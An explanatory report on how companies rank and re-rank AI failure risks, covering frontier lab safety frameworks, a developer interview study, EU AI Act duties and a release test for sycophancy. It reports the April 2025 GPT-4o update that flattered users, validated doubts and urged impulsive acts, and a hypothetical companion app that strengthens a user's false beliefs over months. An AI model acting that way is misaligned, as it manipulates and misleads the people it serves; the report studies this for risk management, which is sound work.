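Past incidents are weak evidence about rare disasters. If 30 comparable models had caused no catastrophe, the rule of three would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 10 per model. Google also considers what other public models can do, reasoning that if they are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but the total risk can remain high if every company reasons this way.

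OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 to concentrate on capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, The Decoder reported. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards, according to *Path to Astra*. The August announcement is a good example of how to treat uncertainty about a severe harm, because OpenAI took the danger seriously before it had proof instead of leaving an unmeasured failure at a low occurrence score.

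It is less clear when a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that nobody can tell how much assurance is enough. OpenAI has since proposed something more demanding. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. OpenAI concedes that such a case is harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

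The thresholds are also less firm than they may look. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its current policy, Anthropic presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them alone. It still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace. That may be right, but it makes the priority of a catastrophic risk depend partly on what competitors do, even though the harm would be just as severe either way.

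Even so, a company can put a severe risk first when nothing has gone wrong. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. A ranking based only on past incidents would have given the company no reason for the delay.

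## Deciding who ranks and when to rank again

The people who know a product best usually rank its failures, but they may also miss a deadline if they rank a serious failure first. Their ranking can also become outdated as the product's model, uses and users change. A company therefore needs rules about who ranks the failures and when they must rank them again.

### What 35 developers put first

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. All built agents, AI products that can use tools and carry out several steps on their own. Each developer chose the three most concerning principles for their product from a list of eight, such as fairness and accountability, then rated how relevant the risks under those three were. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer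 ranked them and explained the order.

The table shows how many developers raised each consideration. Many raised more than one.

| Consideration | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| How well the agent does its task | 14 |
| Whether people will trust and use it | 13 |
| How bad a failure in live use would be | 12 |
| Legal and regulatory trouble | 11 |
| Clients' concerns and current business goals | 9 |

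Some of these considerations protect users as well as the company. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, ranked invented answers high because they could cost users a lot of money. But another gave a low rank to the risk that someone would exploit users' trust in the agent, because that work came much later on the product's road map.

Developers mostly left out wider harms before they began ranking. When choosing three principles each, 24 developers included performance and testing, but only three included human, social and environmental wellbeing and only two included fairness. Partly for this reason, the effect on jobs appeared in only one developer's set of five risks. The study is therefore better evidence of what developers look for than of how they would rank job losses against, say, a crash. Lee and colleagues contrast their results with a survey of about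 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the public's top concerns about AI. The contrast is weaker for privacy, since 14 developers worried about agents leaking confidential or personal information.

Fourteen developers also mentioned their confidence in the model, tools and other components, and they tended to rank a risk lower when that confidence was high. One was less concerned about an agent calling the wrong functions because, the developer said, larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". That would be a good reason if tests on this product supported it, but a general impression of newer models isn't enough.

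Nine developers considered how hard a risk would be to fix. One ranked leaks of company data high because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Risks with apparently simple fixes tended to move down the ranking. This is partly reasonable, because a team should start early on a problem it doesn't know how to solve. But the same reasoning might lead the operator of deployment B, the free general chatbot, to leave its broken crisis line link until last because it is easy to fix.

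These numbers come from one company, and every developer interviewed had already worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more aware of risks than most developers. The counts show only who brought up a subject. Eleven developers mentioned regulation, but the other 24 may also have thought it important. The study also relies on developers' own accounts of their decisions.

### How a ranking goes wrong

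Lee and colleagues propose motivating developers with shared examples of successful fixes and stories about people whom AI has harmed. They add that this works only if managers give risk work the same weight as commercial goals. They tested neither idea. The remedies below are also untested, but they should take little effort and they address specific problems that the interviews suggest.

**Scores that fit the schedule.** Nine developers described putting off safeguards because of time pressure, and 22 mentioned the engineering cost. Nobody has to lie for this to affect a ranking, because most scores are uncertain enough to leave some room. Suppose a company must act on any RPN of 100 or more, and a failure in deployment C, the companion app, scores 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection:

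- Before: 8 × 4 × 4 = 128
- After someone lowers detection by one point: 8 × 4 × 3 = 96

The company no longer has to do anything. Warning signs include scores that fall shortly before a release without new testing, and a cluster of failures scored just below the cut-off.

Someone whose deadline and bonus don't depend on the launch should set the final score. An outsider knows less about the product, so the outsider and the product team can score each failure separately, then discuss any scores that differ by two points or more. A small company could borrow an engineer from another product.

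When affected people have no say in the ranking, the worksheet's effects column tends to list complaints, lost sales and bad publicity but leave out harm to people. The sister in deployment C doesn't use the app, so ordinary user research would never reach her. Sharma and colleagues found that people often like the conversations that mislead them, so asking current users won't reveal much either. The company could ask former users, relatives and people who run support groups to list failures before the scoring starts. They can also help judge severity, but they are unlikely to know how often a failure happens across the whole service.

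Fifteen developers felt limited responsibility for risks in parts that other teams had built or that seemed outside their job. One developer's team had to work around a security weakness in another team's tool because the tool's owners did not treat it as a priority. In deployment C, the slow strengthening of false beliefs could easily end up with no team responsible for it. The model's supplier can show that single answers are usually fine, and the memory team can show that the character remembers correctly, but neither is responsible for what happens over six months.

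Each failure needs one named person as its owner, even when its causes lie in several components. That person also needs the authority to delay a release, or quick access to someone who has it. Signs that a failure lacks such an owner are an owner column that is blank or names a whole department, or a row that stays the same through several reviews.

Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards also ran on language models. Ten said they lacked good ways to assess risks. In a worksheet, an untested safeguard shows up as a residual score that is lower than the inherent score, with no test result beside it. The scorer should leave the inherent score in place until the row contains a test result, its date and the version of the model tested.

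A written reason for every lowered rank makes all four errors easier to find. An entry for deployment C might look like this:

- **Failure:** Strengthens a false belief over months.
- **Change:** From first place to fifth.
- **Reason:** The character no longer judges what relatives think of the user.
- **Evidence:** No failures in 300 simulated relationships, each three months long, with the current model.
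- **Approved by:** The head of safety, who does not report to the product manager.
- **Reopen if:** The model, the memory or the character's instructions change.

Any reader can check this reasoning. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% per simulated relationship. With 10,000 users, that could still mean up to 100 people, so a reader might reasonably object to fifth place. Raised ranks need a reason too, but lowered ones deserve more scrutiny because schedules and costs usually create pressure to lower them.

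### Events that reopen a ranking

The last line of that entry matters because even an honest ranking goes out of date. At least six kinds of event should prompt a review of a ranking.

| Event | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A new use | Programmers start to run the coding assistant's scripts on live systems | Severity, and whether the existing tests cover the scripts |
| A new user group | A school gives the general chatbot to 12-year-olds | Severity for that group |
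| A tenfold rise in use | Questions about stopping medicines go from 1,000 to 10,000 a day | Failures per day, and whether reviewers can keep up |
| A model update | A supplier replaces the model behind the companion app | Occurrence, and whether the filters still work |
| A weakened safeguard | The second programmer starts approving code without reading it | Detection |
| An incident or near miss | A pharmacist stops a customer from taking a dose the chatbot recommended | Every score for that failure and similar ones |

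A tenfold rise in use is a convenient trigger for ranking again if each occurrence band covers a tenfold range, because it moves a failure up one band. At 20% growth a month, use takes about 13 months to increase tenfold (1.2^13 ≈ 10.7), so the team should compare current use with use at the last ranking, not with last month's. It should also track each type of use separately. If personal advice goes from 0.1% of conversations to 1%, it has grown tenfold even if the total number of conversations hasn't changed.

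Most of these events affect only a few rows, and a team that had to redo the whole worksheet each time would soon stop reporting them. But a model update can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. After an update, the team should retest at least every failure above the severity threshold, including those whose safeguards worked well before.

Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a failure before anyone gets hurt, but they can mislead a team that counts only the good outcome. If the pharmacist happened to ask the right question, the detection score shouldn't improve unless pharmacists reliably ask it.

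Some changes, such as users becoming more attached to a character, are too gradual to count as an event. That is a good reason to also review the ranking on fixed dates, as the World Internet Conference recommends.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it agreed with users too much. The company explained what happened in two posts. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline:

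- **24–25 April:** OpenAI released the update.
- **27 April:** By that Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm.
- **28 April:** OpenAI began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and up to two more to remove the update completely. During that time the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a small rise in such answers could have affected many people.

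The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Outsiders can't check this. If OpenAI is right, a team that scored each change separately could have approved them all and missed the failure.

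Before the launch, OpenAI had the following evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none |

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

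OpenAI decided to launch because trial users had responded well, and later called the decision wrong. The trial was poor evidence about sycophancy, since a more sycophantic model might have received better ratings.

The expert testers were right, but that is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may have vague doubts about many harmless updates, and a company that cancelled them all would rarely release anything. A more practical rule is to run a specific test before launch whenever a tester has doubts. In this case, the testers might have given the old and new models the same conversations with mistaken users and counted how often each model agreed with them.

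The product's use had also changed. OpenAI wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether this use had grown tenfold. But personal advice should have prompted a new ranking because it was a new use, and agreeing with a man that his sister despises him can do far more damage than agreeing that his essay is brilliant.

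OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on emotional reliance. So it had listed the failure mode, but had not given it enough priority to include a test in its launch process. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to that process;
- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it can measure them only indirectly and user trials look good;
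- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The second promise matters most for a ranking because it lets a behavioural problem stop a release instead of just lowering a score. But OpenAI made these promises within a week of the incident, and they let it decide how bad a problem must be. OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests. Newer models also did much better than GPT-4o in Transluce's tests, but this doesn't show that the new launch rules were responsible.

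### A release test for sycophancy

Transluce's simulated users show one way to test for sycophancy in 2026, and a company can run the same kind of conversation before a launch. It can also start with something simpler, by asking the model the same question twice. One version is neutral, and in the other the user states a false belief. Then

Sycophancy effect = P(wrong answer when the user states the false belief) − P(wrong answer to the neutral question)

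Suppose the model is wrong in 4% of neutral conversations about medicines and in 9% of those where the user is mistaken. The user's belief accounts for 5 of those 9 percentage points, and the other 4 have other causes.

The test must be large enough to show a change between versions. If the old model agrees with false beliefs in 2% of conversations and the new one in 4%, the standard error of the difference with 1,000 conversations each is

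√(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96/1,000) ≈ 0.0076

or about 0.8 percentage points. A real difference of 2 points would usually stand out. With only 100 conversations each, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, and the company could easily miss a failure that had doubled.

Single questions can't show whether a model gives way when a user insists, or after weeks of agreeable conversation. The company therefore also needs to test Deployment C in long simulated conversations, including some with the character's memory turned on. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Before seeing any results, the company should also decide which ones would block the launch. Otherwise it might adjust the limit to fit the schedule.

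### What the EU requires after release

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for monitoring them after release, collecting and analysing data on how they perform throughout their lives. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, makes the plan part of the system's technical documentation and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

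Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance on how to apply these rules (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

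Reports usually go to a national authority, but the Digital Omnibus sends some to the Commission's AI Office instead. According to EUR-Lex, these include reports about most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and about those that belong to a very large online platform or search engine.

Sources give different start dates for the reporting duty. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. These are also its dates for the postponed high-risk rules.

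The disagreement probably arises because the Omnibus delayed the first three sections of Chapter III but didn't mention Chapter IX. The delayed sections define high-risk systems and set most of their requirements, while the European Commission's *Article 73* places incident reporting in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty to report has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so the later dates are probably right in practice. A cautious provider would still have its reporting procedure ready now.

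These two duties wouldn't cover deployments A and C on any of these dates, since neither is high-risk as described. Even covered providers don't have to report a near miss that harmed nobody. The companion's operator would probably have no duty under Article 73 to report that a user had cut off contact with his sister. The operator should still write a monitoring plan, record such cases and revisit its ranking in light of them.
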